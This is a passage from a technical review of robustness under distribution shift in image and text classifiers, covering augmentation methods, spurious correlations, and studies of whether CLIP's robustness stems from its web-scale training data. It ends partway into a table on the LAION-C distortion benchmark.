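In a larger comparison, Taori and colleagues tested their 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions, including 38 corruptions at several strengths and seven natural shifts, such as ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and neighboring frames of video. Of the models, 86 had a treatment intended to make them robust, such as special augmentation, and 30 had been trained on much more data than the rest. Across these two groups, the correlation between effective robustness under corruption and effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was only 0.24. Many models withstood corruption better than their reference accuracy would predict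 but gained little or nothing on the new photographs in ImageNet-V2.

Robustness to some individual corruptions, including brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted natural robustness better than the average across corruptions did. But training on brightness changes or blur did not give a network substantial effective robustness on the natural datasets. The correlation may reflect some other property that the better networks share.

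Training on larger and more diverse datasets was the main exception, but its benefits on ImageNet-V2 were small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and one trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5 points. A third, trained on 300 million pictures from a private Google collection, had 1.1 points, which reduced its loss of accuracy from 8.6 points to 7.5. Another network trained on the same 300 million pictures had −0.23 points, so dataset size alone does not explain the gains.

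Taori and colleagues also trained networks on fractions of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second, and on subsets of its classes. Effective robustness did not change. These experiments vary only the quantity of data from one source, so they do not show whether diversity matters, as the team suspects, or label quality.

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed the claim that gains on synthetic corruptions do not transfer to natural shifts. They found that augmentation helped substantially on ImageNet-R, their collection of renditions. An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 63.9% of these pictures. AugMix lowered the error to 58.9%, DeepAugment to 57.8%, and the two together to 53.2%, while the error on ordinary photographs of the same classes barely changed. Simple speckle noise lowered it only to 62.1%. They also gathered 1,000 photographs that were already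 blurry when taken, and every method that helped on ImageNet-C helped there too.

Their other datasets gave a different result. For one, they trained networks to recognize types of business from street-level photographs of shop fronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico. The ordinary network's error was 27.2% on similar pictures and 56.7% on shop fronts in France. AugMix reduced the French figure to 55.4%, and the other three augmentation methods made it slightly worse. Photographs from older cameras or earlier years raised the error only a little, even without augmentation. French shops, however, differ in their architecture and the design of their fronts, and changing the texture or color of training images does not reproduce those differences.

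Another dataset shows clothes photographed at different sizes, angles and degrees of concealment. AugMix raised mean average precision on this dataset from 55.1 to 57.3 under shift, but also from 77.6 to 80.4 without shift. The network had become better at recognizing clothes overall, with no sign of extra robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested pre-training, larger networks and changes of architecture, and found that no method, including augmentation, helped in every test.

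The two papers disagree more about conclusions than about measurements. In their own analysis of ImageNet-R, Taori and colleagues also found a large benefit from DeepAugment with AugMix, an effective robustness of 11.2 points, though some models with extra data reached as much as 29.1. The difference lies mainly in the shifts. ImageNet-R changes texture, which these augmentations also change, while the pictures in ImageNet-V2 look much like the original ones, leaving little surface change for augmentation to counter. Mintun and colleagues similarly suggest that gains should transfer to real images where these resemble the synthetic ones. Nobody in this exchange measured that resemblance for the natural datasets, so the explanation is plausible but untested there.

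### Can one tell in advance whether it will help?

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, offer a more general account of when augmentation should work. They describe a picture $x$ by its attributes $y^1,\dots,y^K$, such as the presence of a tumor and the hospital that made the slide. One attribute is the label, and the joint distribution factors as

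$$p(y^{1:K},x)=p(y^{1:K})\;p(x\mid y^{1:K})$$

The assumption here is that a distribution shift changes only how often each combination of attributes occurs, not how the attributes produce an image. Ideal augmentation would use that same process to generate new images for any combination of attributes, such as the same tumor in every hospital's staining. Flips, rotations and color changes are a rough approximation of the process, and how well they work depends on how close the approximation is.

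Wiles and colleagues then trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six datasets. Four show simple objects, and the other two are the tissue slides and camera-trap photographs from WILDS. They set up three kinds of shift. During training, an attribute either correlated with the label, took some values only rarely, or never took some of the values it had at test time.

Standard ImageNet augmentation gave consistent gains under a spurious correlation. It and pre-training on ImageNet were among the most reliable methods for unseen attribute values. For rare values, pre-training worked best and augmentation helped somewhat. Under a spurious correlation, a network trained to change one attribute of a picture while keeping the others performed best, but someone must first specify which attribute to change. The ranking varied with the dataset and the attribute, and Wiles and colleagues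 found no easy way to pick the best method beforehand. Augmentation is therefore a sensible default, but one has to test it on the shift at hand.

More recent work has improved on general-purpose augmentation. *D-GAP* (2025) uses a network's gradients to decide how to alter an image's pixels and frequencies (the coarse and fine patterns that make up the image). On tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital, it reached 96.4% accuracy, against 92.2% for the best generic augmentation method in the comparison. It also did better than a method that an expert had to design for these slides, which varies the colors of the stain. If this result holds more widely, finding the right alterations may require less expert knowledge than it used to.

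Most of the older experiments used convolutional networks trained on ImageNet alone, whereas many current models learn from web-scale data. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports that these models' scores on ImageNet-era tests are close to saturation. Corruption tests now cover newer kinds of system. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), for example, tests vision-language models, which take both images and text, on multiple-choice questions about pictures altered in 49 ways. Tests of this kind show how well a finished model copes with altered pictures, but they cannot show how much of that ability augmentation produced, because they don't compare training with and without it.

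### Classes that lose accuracy

Augmentation can also do harm that an average score hides. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) reports that Balestriero and colleagues found, in experiments on ImageNet, that even ordinary cropping and color changes can make a network perform well on some classes and poorly on others.

This can happen because the assumption that an alteration leaves the label unchanged may hold for one class and fail for another. Lemons and limes differ mainly in color. If a training set has equal numbers of each and the augmentation swaps yellow and green in half of the pictures, a green fruit is as likely to be labeled "lemon" as "lime". Color no longer helps, and the network has to rely on small differences in shape. Umbrellas come in every color, so the same augmentation does not harm recognition of them and may improve it. In general,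 a network that becomes invariant to an alteration discards the information the alteration changes, which some classes need.

The AugMix paper gives an example in which changing the colors of a bird photograph turns it into a picture of a different class. Cropping carries a similar risk, since a tight crop can remove the one part of an object that distinguishes it from similar objects. Closely related classes are probably most at risk because they have the fewest distinguishing features.

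Such losses are easy to miss. In a test with 1,000 equally common classes, a fall of 20 points in one class lowers the average by only 0.02 points. An engineer who selects augmentations by average accuracy could adopt one that badly reduces accuracy on the class that matters most, perhaps a rare disease. As with worst-group accuracy, the remedy is to measure accuracy on each class separately. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) compares the range of accuracies across classes with and without augmentation. It also proposes a training method that, in tests on five datasets, reduced how much augmentation widened that range.

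## Can augmentation be aimed at a known spurious feature?

Engineers who know that a feature is spurious can alter it on purpose. In the cats-and-dogs example, they could cut each animal out of its photograph and paste it onto an indoor or outdoor background chosen at random. The animals would look the same, but the background would no longer predict which one is in the picture.

In the blurry version of the example, the outline identifies the animal correctly 85% of the time and the setting 90%. After the swap, the setting is right only 50% of the time, so ERM favors the outline, and reference accuracy falls by five points. ERM still favors the outline if engineers keep the original photographs and add one swapped copy of each, because the setting then agrees with the animal in only 70% of the training pictures. But if the outline were right only 65% of the time, ERM trained on this mixed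 set would use the setting again.

### Imitating an intervention

Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, explain in causal terms why this works. In their example of cow and camel photographs, the country where a photograph is taken affects both the animal and the landscape, so cows appear mostly on green pasture. An intervention, such as moving a cow to a desert, would break this correlation, but it is impossible for photographs that already exist. Altering the photographs can replace the intervention if it has the same effect.

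Let $h_d$ stand for the features that depend on the domain, such as the color of the landscape, and $h_y$ for those that depend on the label, such as the animal's shape. A process $f$ turns both into the picture $x=f(h_d,h_y)$. If $\mathrm{do}(h_d)$ means setting the domain features by hand to random values, the condition is

$$\mathrm{aug}\big(f(h_d,h_y)\big)=f\big(\mathrm{do}(h_d),h_y\big)$$

Editing the background of a photograph must give the same picture as changing the real background before taking it. Cutting and pasting meets this condition only roughly, because a cat cut from a photo of a lamp-lit room still has the lamp's light on its fur when pasted onto a lawn.

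Ilse and colleagues tested the idea on Colored MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits colored red or green. The task is to tell low digits from high ones, but a random quarter of the labels are wrong, so a rule based on shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Color agrees with the label for 80% of the digits in one training set, 90% in another and only 10% in the test set. ERM scored 17.1% on the test set. Randomly changing hue and position during training raised accuracy to 74.1%, close to the 75% limit.

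A program chose those two alterations from a list of ten. For each alteration, it trained a classifier to recognize which training set an altered picture came from, and it kept the two that made the classifier least accurate. The choice matters, because applying all ten at once lowered test accuracy to 65.4%, and lowered it from 74.9% to 58.8% on a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Random rotation caused much of that second drop, probably because animals and people are usually upright.

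Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that there is usually no way to check whether the alterations cover every feature that depends on the domain. Partial coverage can still help. In a simulation with five such features, randomizing at least three gave a lower error than ERM, even when the added noise also damaged features that depended on the label.

### Keeping the useful part of the background

A feature can differ between domains and still help predict the label. In camera-trap pictures, the type of habitat is useful at every camera, since African elephants don't live in Guatemalan forests, but the number of trees behind an animal depends only on where someone put the camera. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, therefore propose randomizing only the domain features that have no lasting relation to the label.

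They compare the options in a linear model with $D$ training domains and $p$ domain-dependent features, where $D<p$. Without augmentation, the expected error on new domains exceeds the lowest possible error by at least $C(1-D/p)$, where $C$ grows with the importance of the useful domain features. Generic augmentation, such as flipping, leaves this bound unchanged even with unlimited pictures from each domain, because more pictures from the same few cameras don't reveal which parts of the background matter. Randomizing every domain feature also destroys the useful ones, so the excess is exactly $C$ however many domains there are. With targeted augmentation, the excess shrinks roughly as $(\log D)/D$ once there are enough domains to learn the useful features.

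Gao and colleagues then tested one targeted augmentation on each of three datasets. For wildlife, they pasted the animal onto a background from a camera that had also recorded that species. For tissue slides, they used an existing method that varies the color of the stain. The table gives accuracy for the tissue slides and macro F1 for the other two datasets. Macro F1 is a score out of 100 that penalizes missed and false identifications and counts every species equally. All results are for cameras, hospitals or microphones absent from training.

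| Data | Randomized | Kept | Best other method | Targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs | Details of the background | Habitat | 33.3 | 36.5 |
| Tissue slides | Stain color | Cell shape, signs of cancer stage | 75.3 | 90.5 |
| Birdsong recordings | Low-level noise, recording volume | Sounds typical of the region | 31.8 | 37.8 |

To check whether keeping the habitat matters, they also pasted animals onto backgrounds from any camera. This scored 34.7, compared with 36.5 when the habitat was kept and 30.2 without augmentation. For birdsong, mixing recordings from different regions scored 33.7, compared with 37.8 when mixing stayed within a region and 27.8 without augmentation. Most of the gain therefore came from randomizing the background, and a smaller part from doing so selectively. The wildlife method also had positive effective robustness, whereas generic augmentations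 only moved networks along the usual line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution performance.

The gains were smaller for CLIP, the model pre-trained on captioned images. Targeted augmentation during fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the tissue slides from 96.0% to 97.1% and its wildlife score from 43.5 to 45.5.

### Edited text

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, took the opposite approach with text, changing the features that determine the label and leaving the rest alone. They paid people to make negative movie reviews positive and positive ones negative, without unnecessary changes. One editor changed one of the "worst" scenes in a sports movie to one of the "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. A word such as "horror" stays in both versions, so it appears once with each label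 and no longer predicts either.

A small network trained on 3,400 original reviews scored 80.4% on new original reviews and 59.6% on revised ones. Another, trained on 1,700 originals plus their revisions, scored 81.5% and 92.0%. The improvement on revised reviews is weak evidence of general robustness, since the second network had trained on the same kind of edit. Amazon product reviews are a better test, and training on the revisions raised accuracy on them from 65.9% to 82.7%. The gain was smaller for BERT, a pre-trained language model, which went from 80.0% to 85.1%.

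Later studies of other language tasks had mixed results. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, trace the problem to relevant features that the editors leave unchanged. Suppose a network must decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, and the first describes two children eating pizza. An editor creates a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence. The word "two" now appears with both labels, so it looks as irrelevant as "horror" does in the movie reviews. A network trained on many such pairs may check only the verb and miss the contradiction when the second sentence mentions three children. Joshi and He prove that, in a linear model, editing too few of the relevant features can cause more error than not editing at all.

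The same thing happened with real edits. They trained RoBERTa, another pre-trained language model, on 1,400 examples in which every edit only inserted words. Compared with a model trained on 1,400 ordinary examples, it was more accurate on new insertions (79.3% versus 74.9%) but less accurate on edits that changed a negation (55.0% versus 69.3%). Using more kinds of edit, with the same number of examples, improved accuracy on a different dataset. When they instead added more of the existing edited data, it stopped outperforming ordinary data at about 2,000 examples and did worse beyond that.

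The edits also strengthened a spurious feature. Sentences with a negation such as "not" were contradictions even more often in the edited data than in the original. On sentences with a negation that were not contradictions, training on edited examples gave 55.7% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for training on ordinary ones.

Greater variety may reduce these problems. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to write looser revisions that change more of the text. In some settings, these revisions improved sentiment classifiers more than people's minimal edits did.

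### Generated images

Image generators have made it easier to replace backgrounds. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, proceed as follows:

1. One pre-trained network finds the object in each training picture, and a second traces its outline.
2. A generator paints four new backgrounds around the object from written prompts. For Waterbirds, the prompts describe an ocean, a lake, mountains and a forest.
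3. The classifier's main network trains without labels to produce similar internal features for the same object on different backgrounds.
4. The whole classifier then trains on the labels with group DRO, a method that gives the most weight to the group with the highest loss.

One of their tests is a real version of the cats-and-dogs problem. In their subset of the MetaShift dataset, the training cats are on sofas and beds and the training dogs are near benches and bicycles, while all the test animals are on or near shelves. Worst-group accuracy was 61.3% with ERM, 67.1% with group DRO alone, 78.3% with the best earlier method in the comparison and 81.7% with their method. DDB, a 2025 method in the same comparison that uses a generator to repaint the object instead of the background, reached 78.2%.

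On Waterbirds, their method reached 92.5%, 0.1 points above the best earlier method, which recombines parts of existing pictures. Without the third step, it reached 89.6%, below the 91.6% they list for group DRO without generated images. This comparison is rough because the training settings differ, but it gives no sign that simply adding generated images to the training set helps on Waterbirds.

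A generator trained on biased data might reproduce the bias. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) tests this on chest X-rays in which the patient's sex correlates with fluid around the lungs. The experimenters trained generators on the biased data, then used them to produce as many new images as there were originals, with the correlation reversed. The added images improved the classifier at every level of bias tested.

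### How many pairs are enough?

Swapping an image's background produces an *invariant pair*, two inputs that differ only in ways that should not affect the answer. Real pairs are scarce, and they are imperfect because two photographs of the same bird may differ in pose as well as background. Bai, Currie and colleagues ask in *GRIT* (2025, revised in 2026) when a collection of such imperfect pairs is good enough.

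Their method works on the features that a pre-trained network computes and leaves that network unchanged. Let $\delta_j$ be the difference between the features of the two members of pair $j$, out of $k$ pairs. They compute

$$\widetilde\Sigma=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\delta_j\delta_j^{\top}$$

and find its $r$ leading eigenvectors, which are the directions in which the pairs differ most. They remove those directions from every example's features and train a classifier on what remains. If the pairs differ mainly in background, this removes most of the information about the background.

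The theory assumes that the spurious features occupy some linear directions and that the remaining features have the same relation to the label in every environment. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the noise in the pairs, $d$ the number of feature dimensions and $g$ the strength of the true differences along the spurious direction that the pairs vary least. With enough pairs, the extra error from imperfect pairs is at most roughly proportional to

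$$\left(\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{g}}+\frac{\sigma^2}{g}\right)\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}$$

Quadrupling the number of pairs therefore halves this bound. But if the pairs barely vary one of the spurious features, $g$ is close to zero, and collecting more pairs of the same kind helps little.

In UrbanCars, both the background and a nearby object correlate with the type of car. ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 20.4%. GRIT raised this to 56.7% with 256 pairs that varied only the background, to 43.8% with 256 pairs that varied only the object, and to 71.9% with 128 of each. The background-only pairs also lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 68.4% on pictures where only the object was misleading, presumably because the classifier relied more on the object once it could no longer use the background.

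Pairs were less useful than group labels on Waterbirds. With 240 pairs, GRIT raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 52.7% to 70.1%, but group DRO, which uses group labels, reached 79.8% without pairs. Combining the two methods gave 81.9%. These figures are low partly because Bai and colleagues trained only a classifier on fixed features.

### When nobody knows the spurious feature

All these methods require knowing which feature is spurious, or at least having data that reveal it. Gao and colleagues knew that stain color varies between hospitals for reasons unrelated to cancer, and Yadav and colleagues wrote prompts about water and land because they knew how Waterbirds was made. Even the program that chose hue for Colored MNIST needed information on which training set each digit came from.

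Generated images can help confirm that a classifier relies on a spurious feature, but someone has to suspect that feature first. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes altering only the view from which an X-ray appears to have been taken and counting how often a classifier's diagnosis changes. Diagnoses changed more often when view and disease had been more strongly correlated in training, while the changes caused by ordinary flips and color shifts showed no such trend.

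Other methods try to infer the spurious feature. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network, then trains again with extra weight on the examples that the first network got wrong, in the hope that a spurious feature caused those errors. It needs no group labels for training, but its users have usually relied on them to choose settings. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) lists a worst-group accuracy for JTT on CelebA of 81.1% with group labels for the validation data and 40.6% without them. ERM scored 44.6%. Much of JTT's apparent success at inferring the spurious feature therefore depended on group labels that already identified it.

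SAGE uses no group labels at either stage. It sorts the pictures of each class into clusters by their features in a pre-trained network, fine-tunes an image generator to imitate each cluster, and generates more pictures for the rare clusters. Its worst-group accuracy was 89.5% on Waterbirds, 85.7% on CelebA and 79.1% on MetaShift. The CelebA result is 7.7 points better than that of the best earlier method that used no group labels. Luo and colleagues caution that a rare cluster may reflect pose or lighting instead of a spurious feature.

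In *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) do better still without generating images. Their method, CHORD, uses several pre-trained networks to find examples that look more like another class than their own. It then tests whether suppressing what sets these examples apart moves them back towards their own class. CHORD retrains the classifier's last layer with extra weight on the examples that pass this test. Worst-group accuracy was 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA, slightly higher than group DRO achieved with group labels. On chest X-rays it was 71.4%, compared with 31.2% for ERM and 74.5% for group DRO.

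The Waterbirds result is less impressive than it looks. CHORD retrains the last layer on the validation set, where half of each kind of bird appears on each background, so bird type and background are already uncorrelated. CelebA provides better evidence that the method's groupings carry useful information. When Li and colleagues replaced the groupings from the other pre-trained networks with random ones, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 89.1% to 75.3%.

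These methods rely on exceptions in the data, such as the few cats outdoors, but a feature can have exceptions whether or not it is spurious. A program that clusters wildlife photographs might well group them by habitat, and balancing those groups would weaken a clue that is useful at every camera. If every cat in the training set were indoors and every dog outdoors, there would be no exceptions to find, and the setting would predict the label as well as the animal does.

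## Do web-scale pre-trained models generalize to new domains, or have they already seen them?

Targeted augmentation works only when someone knows what will change. Pre-training on web images doesn't require that knowledge, because a large enough collection probably includes cats indoors, outdoors, at night and in oil paint. Taori and colleagues suspected that diverse data helps, and models trained on web data have since done far better than earlier models on test sets such as ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

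Those test sets are out-of-distribution for a network trained on ImageNet, but they may not be for one trained on web data. If the training data contain millions of drawings, a good score on drawings is evidence of ordinary learning and doesn't show how well the model would perform on a kind of image absent from its training data.

### How CLIP learns from captions

Most research on this question concerns CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), a model from OpenAI. To train CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) gathered 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns text into a vector of the same length. Training pushes each image's vector towards the vector of its own text and away from the vectors of other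 texts.

Let $u_i$ be the vector of image $i$ and $v_i$ the vector of its text, both scaled to length 1, so that $u_i^{\top}v_j$ is large when the two point in similar directions. For a batch of $N$ pairs, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i^{\top}v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{u_i^{\top}v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{u_i^{\top}v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{u_j^{\top}v_i/\tau}}\right]$$

The first term trains the model to pick the text that belongs to image $i$ from all $N$ texts in the batch. The second trains it to pick the image that belongs to a given text from all $N$ images. The learned parameter $\tau$ sets how heavily the loss weighs wrong pairs that the model scores as close matches. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs. Such a batch contains many pictures of dogs, so recognizing "dog" isn't enough to pick the right caption, and the breed, setting and style of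 the picture also become useful. Their first design tried to predict the exact words of each caption, and it learned to recognize ImageNet's classes roughly twelve times more slowly than this one.

To classify a picture with CLIP, the user writes a sentence for each possible class, such as "A photo of a cat" and "A photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the sentence whose vector is closest to the picture's. This is called *zero-shot* classification because the model has not trained on any labeled examples from the dataset. Using a full sentence instead of the class name alone raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging over 80 different sentences added another 3.5. Some class names are ambiguous on their own. For example, ImageNet has two classes named "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine.

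The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet, about the same as the original ResNet-50, which had trained on all 1.28 million labeled images. CLIP's results under distribution shift drew more attention. The table compares CLIP with Noisy Student, one of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers of the time.

| Test set | Noisy Student | CLIP, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 88.3% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 80.2% | 70.1% |
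| ObjectNet | 68.5% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 74.7% | 88.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 47.6% | 60.2% |

CLIP was 12 points worse on ImageNet but 14 points better on ImageNet-R. Across seven natural shifts, the CLIP models narrowed the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and under shift by up to 75%. Radford and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that a model never trained on ImageNet can't have learned correlations peculiar to it, though it can still exploit spurious correlations that its own training data share with the test set.

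*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) confirms CLIP's robustness advantage under natural shifts, but reports that on its other tests CLIP was generally no more robust than the corresponding standard models.

Radford and colleagues also built a near-duplicate detector and ran it on 35 datasets to find test images that were in CLIP's training data. The median overlap was 2.2%, and it rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. But the detector can't find training images that only share a style with the test set, and they suggest that CLIP's large gain on ImageNet-R probably reflects the amount of creative content in its training data.

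On the handwritten digits of the original MNIST, CLIP scored 88%, less than the 92.5% of a simple linear classifier trained on the raw pixels. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data and found almost no images resembling those digits. They conclude that CLIP does little about the underlying brittleness of deep networks, and they call it "a naive assumption" that collecting enough data will make all data in-distribution.

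### Language, loss or data?

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, so its robustness could have come from any of them. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes: the size of the training set, its distribution, the captions, the text prompts and the contrastive loss.

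Experiments by Taori and colleagues with fractions of ImageNet had already suggested that training set size was an unlikely cause of CLIP's robustness. To test whether the captions were the cause, Fang and colleagues needed pictures with both captions and class labels. Much of ImageNet came from the photo site Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 training pictures. They trained one network on the captions, as in CLIP, and another on the class labels of the same pictures. When accuracy on shifted data was plotted against ordinary accuracy, both networks fell on roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

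A second experiment took the opposite approach, starting with 15 million captioned Flickr photographs on which CLIP training was known to produce robust models. Fang and colleagues first trained a network on the pictures alone. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, which gave crude labels for 1.7 million pictures, and fine-tuned the network on those as an ordinary classifier. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under shift. CLIP, trained on all the captions, reached 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two had similar effective robustness.

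The prompts and the loss did not explain the effective robustness either. In more than a hundred trials with different prompt wordings, including random words, any gain in effective robustness came with a loss of accuracy, and mixing in random guesses could produce the same effect. Networks trained on ImageNet with contrastive and related losses, but without text, showed little or no effective robustness.

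The remaining explanation is the distribution of the training images. Captions matter indirectly, because they let researchers use varied pictures that nobody has labeled. The experiments are convincing about the role of language, though they were run at a much smaller scale than OpenAI's. But "the training distribution" covers at least two possibilities. Varied photographs might teach a network what a dog looks like well enough for it to recognize a drawing of one, or the training data might already contain many drawings of dogs.

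### Removing the closest matches

*Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out that OpenAI has not released the original CLIP model's training data, so nobody outside OpenAI could settle this question with that model. Researchers instead used LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. A CLIP model trained on it performs about as well as the original.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch have near-duplicates in LAION-400M, while 0.04% have them in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION was also more accurate on sketches that were more similar to its training images, with similarity measured by the angle between the images' vectors in an existing CLIP model. It correctly classified about 35% of the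 sketches with no close counterpart in the training data, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

To find out how much of the performance depended on such matches, they made LAION as unlike each test set as ImageNet is. For every test image $t$, they removed each LAION image $x$ for which

$$s(t,x)>\max_{z\in\text{ImageNet}}s(t,z)$$

If the ImageNet picture most similar to a sketch of a dog has a similarity of 0.6, the rule removes every LAION picture with a higher similarity to that sketch. They started from a deduplicated version of LAION with 200 million images and added ImageNet's training pictures. For ImageNet-Sketch, the rule removed 8.3 million images. They then trained a CLIP model from scratch on the rest.

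Removing close matches to the test images from CLIP's training data lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. A separate removal of 5.7 million images lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-R from 72.9% to 69.5%. A model trained only on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14% on the sketches, so close matches explained about five points of CLIP's lead there and left about 30 unexplained. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that CLIP had learned more general features because of the scale and diversity of its training data.

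However, the rule removes images individually. It discards a sketch of a dog that closely resembles one in the test set but keeps a sketch of a horse in the same style. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this and did not claim to have removed the whole sketch domain. They doubted that anyone could draw the boundary of that domain fairly, since it would have to account for tattoos and small drawings on objects in photographs.

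### Removing a whole domain

A year later, much the same team published *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes near-copies of test images in the training data from *domain contamination*, the presence of the kind of image a test is meant to hold out. A training set with no near-copies can still contain many images of that kind.

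Their two domains are natural images and renditions, which include sketches, paintings, clip art and other graphics. A picture that preserves fine texture counts as natural, even if it is blurry or watermarked, while one with flat or simplified texture counts as a rendition. A third class, ambiguous, covers collages, tattoos on a clearly visible arm, and pictures that are mostly text.

One of the researchers sorted 19,000 random LAION images by this rule, at 750 to 1,000 an hour. Two colleagues later sorted 3,000 of them again, and the majority vote matched the original label for 93%. The team trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labeled images and kept the best one for each domain. To keep the domains clean, they set each classifier's threshold so that 98% of the validation images it accepted belonged to its domain. At that threshold, the natural-image classifier accepted only 41% of the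 natural images in the validation set. The pool of 200 million images was still large enough to produce LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million.

The 2023 experiment removed training images that were too similar to any of six test sets, but the same classifiers showed that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions. The test sets were mixed too, and only 859 of 1,000 pictures from ImageNet-R were clearly renditions. The team therefore also made cleaned versions of the test sets, which include the ImageNet family and DomainNet, a collection of everyday objects shown in photographs, paintings, sketches and other styles.

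They then trained CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million images and averaged the accuracy over the cleaned tests:

| Training images (57 million in each case) | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in the training data, the model lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions and none on photographs. A random sample of LAION differs from LAION-Natural in more than its renditions, because it also contains the many ambiguous images that the filter rejects. The second row is the most informative because only renditions were swapped in. This brought the accuracy back, so their absence is the likely cause of the drop.

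Using more training data didn't close the gap. Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with training sets of 4, 16, 30 and 45 million images, each time dividing the accuracy of a model trained on natural images by that of a model trained on a random sample of the same size. On most rendition tests the ratio stayed near 0.4, and they expect it to hold at larger scales too. The flat trend is decent evidence for that, but the biggest models train on billions of images, and all of these experiments used one fairly small architecture.

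The effective robustness results divide in the same way. On renditions, models trained on LAION-Natural had the lowest effective robustness of all the LAION models, and their performance fell to about the level of ImageNet-trained networks. On ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and a set of difficult photographs, they were as robust as models trained on unfiltered LAION. CLIP's advantage on new photographs therefore doesn't depend on having seen drawings, and varied photographs may well be enough to produce it. Confirming this would require removing a domain of photographs, such as pictures from unusual angles, and retraining.

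Natural images were of some use for recognizing renditions. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance, although part of it could come from stray renditions, because a filter with 98% precision would still let about a million images that aren't clearly natural into a set of 57 million. An experiment that added renditions step by step to a fixed number of natural images gives better evidence of transfer. The more natural images a model started with, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions. What the model learned from photographs evidently helped with drawings once it had some drawings to learn from. Still, a small number of renditions helped more than a much larger number of extra photographs.

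The two studies by Mayilvahanan and colleagues conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The 2023 model was trained without the closest matches to the test sketches but with millions of other renditions, and it did well. The 2024 model was trained with almost no renditions and did badly. One explanation is that CLIP can recognize a sketch of a dog by combining what it learned from photographs of dogs and sketches of other things. Mayilvahanan and colleagues raise this possibility in the 2023 paper but leave it open. The comparison doesn't prove it, because the pruned data probably still contained sketches of dogs that were different enough from the test sketches to escape pruning.

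### Distortions made to be unfamiliar

Filtering requires access to the training data and days of new training for every model. Li and colleagues built LAION-C to test finished models instead. They first searched LAION for pictures like those in ImageNet-C and easily found ones with similar noise, blur, weather and digital damage. They then invented six distortions so artificial that the web is unlikely to contain them.

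They applied each distortion at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad classes such as bird, boat and chair, producing about 131,000 test images. Nineteen students in a darkened room classified some of these images, completing 11,400 trials in total. Each image stayed on screen for 2.5 seconds, and the student then had 2 seconds to click one of 16 icons. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models on the same task.

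The table gives accuracy averaged over the five distortion strengths. EVA-G, a very large network pre-trained by filling in hidden parts of images, had the highest overall score. The last column gives the accuracy of a CLIP model, trained on two billion LAION images and then on ImageNet, before and after extra training on pictures with these exact distortions.

| Distortion | What it does to the photograph | Best person | EVA-G | CLIP model, before → after |
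|---|---|---|---|---|
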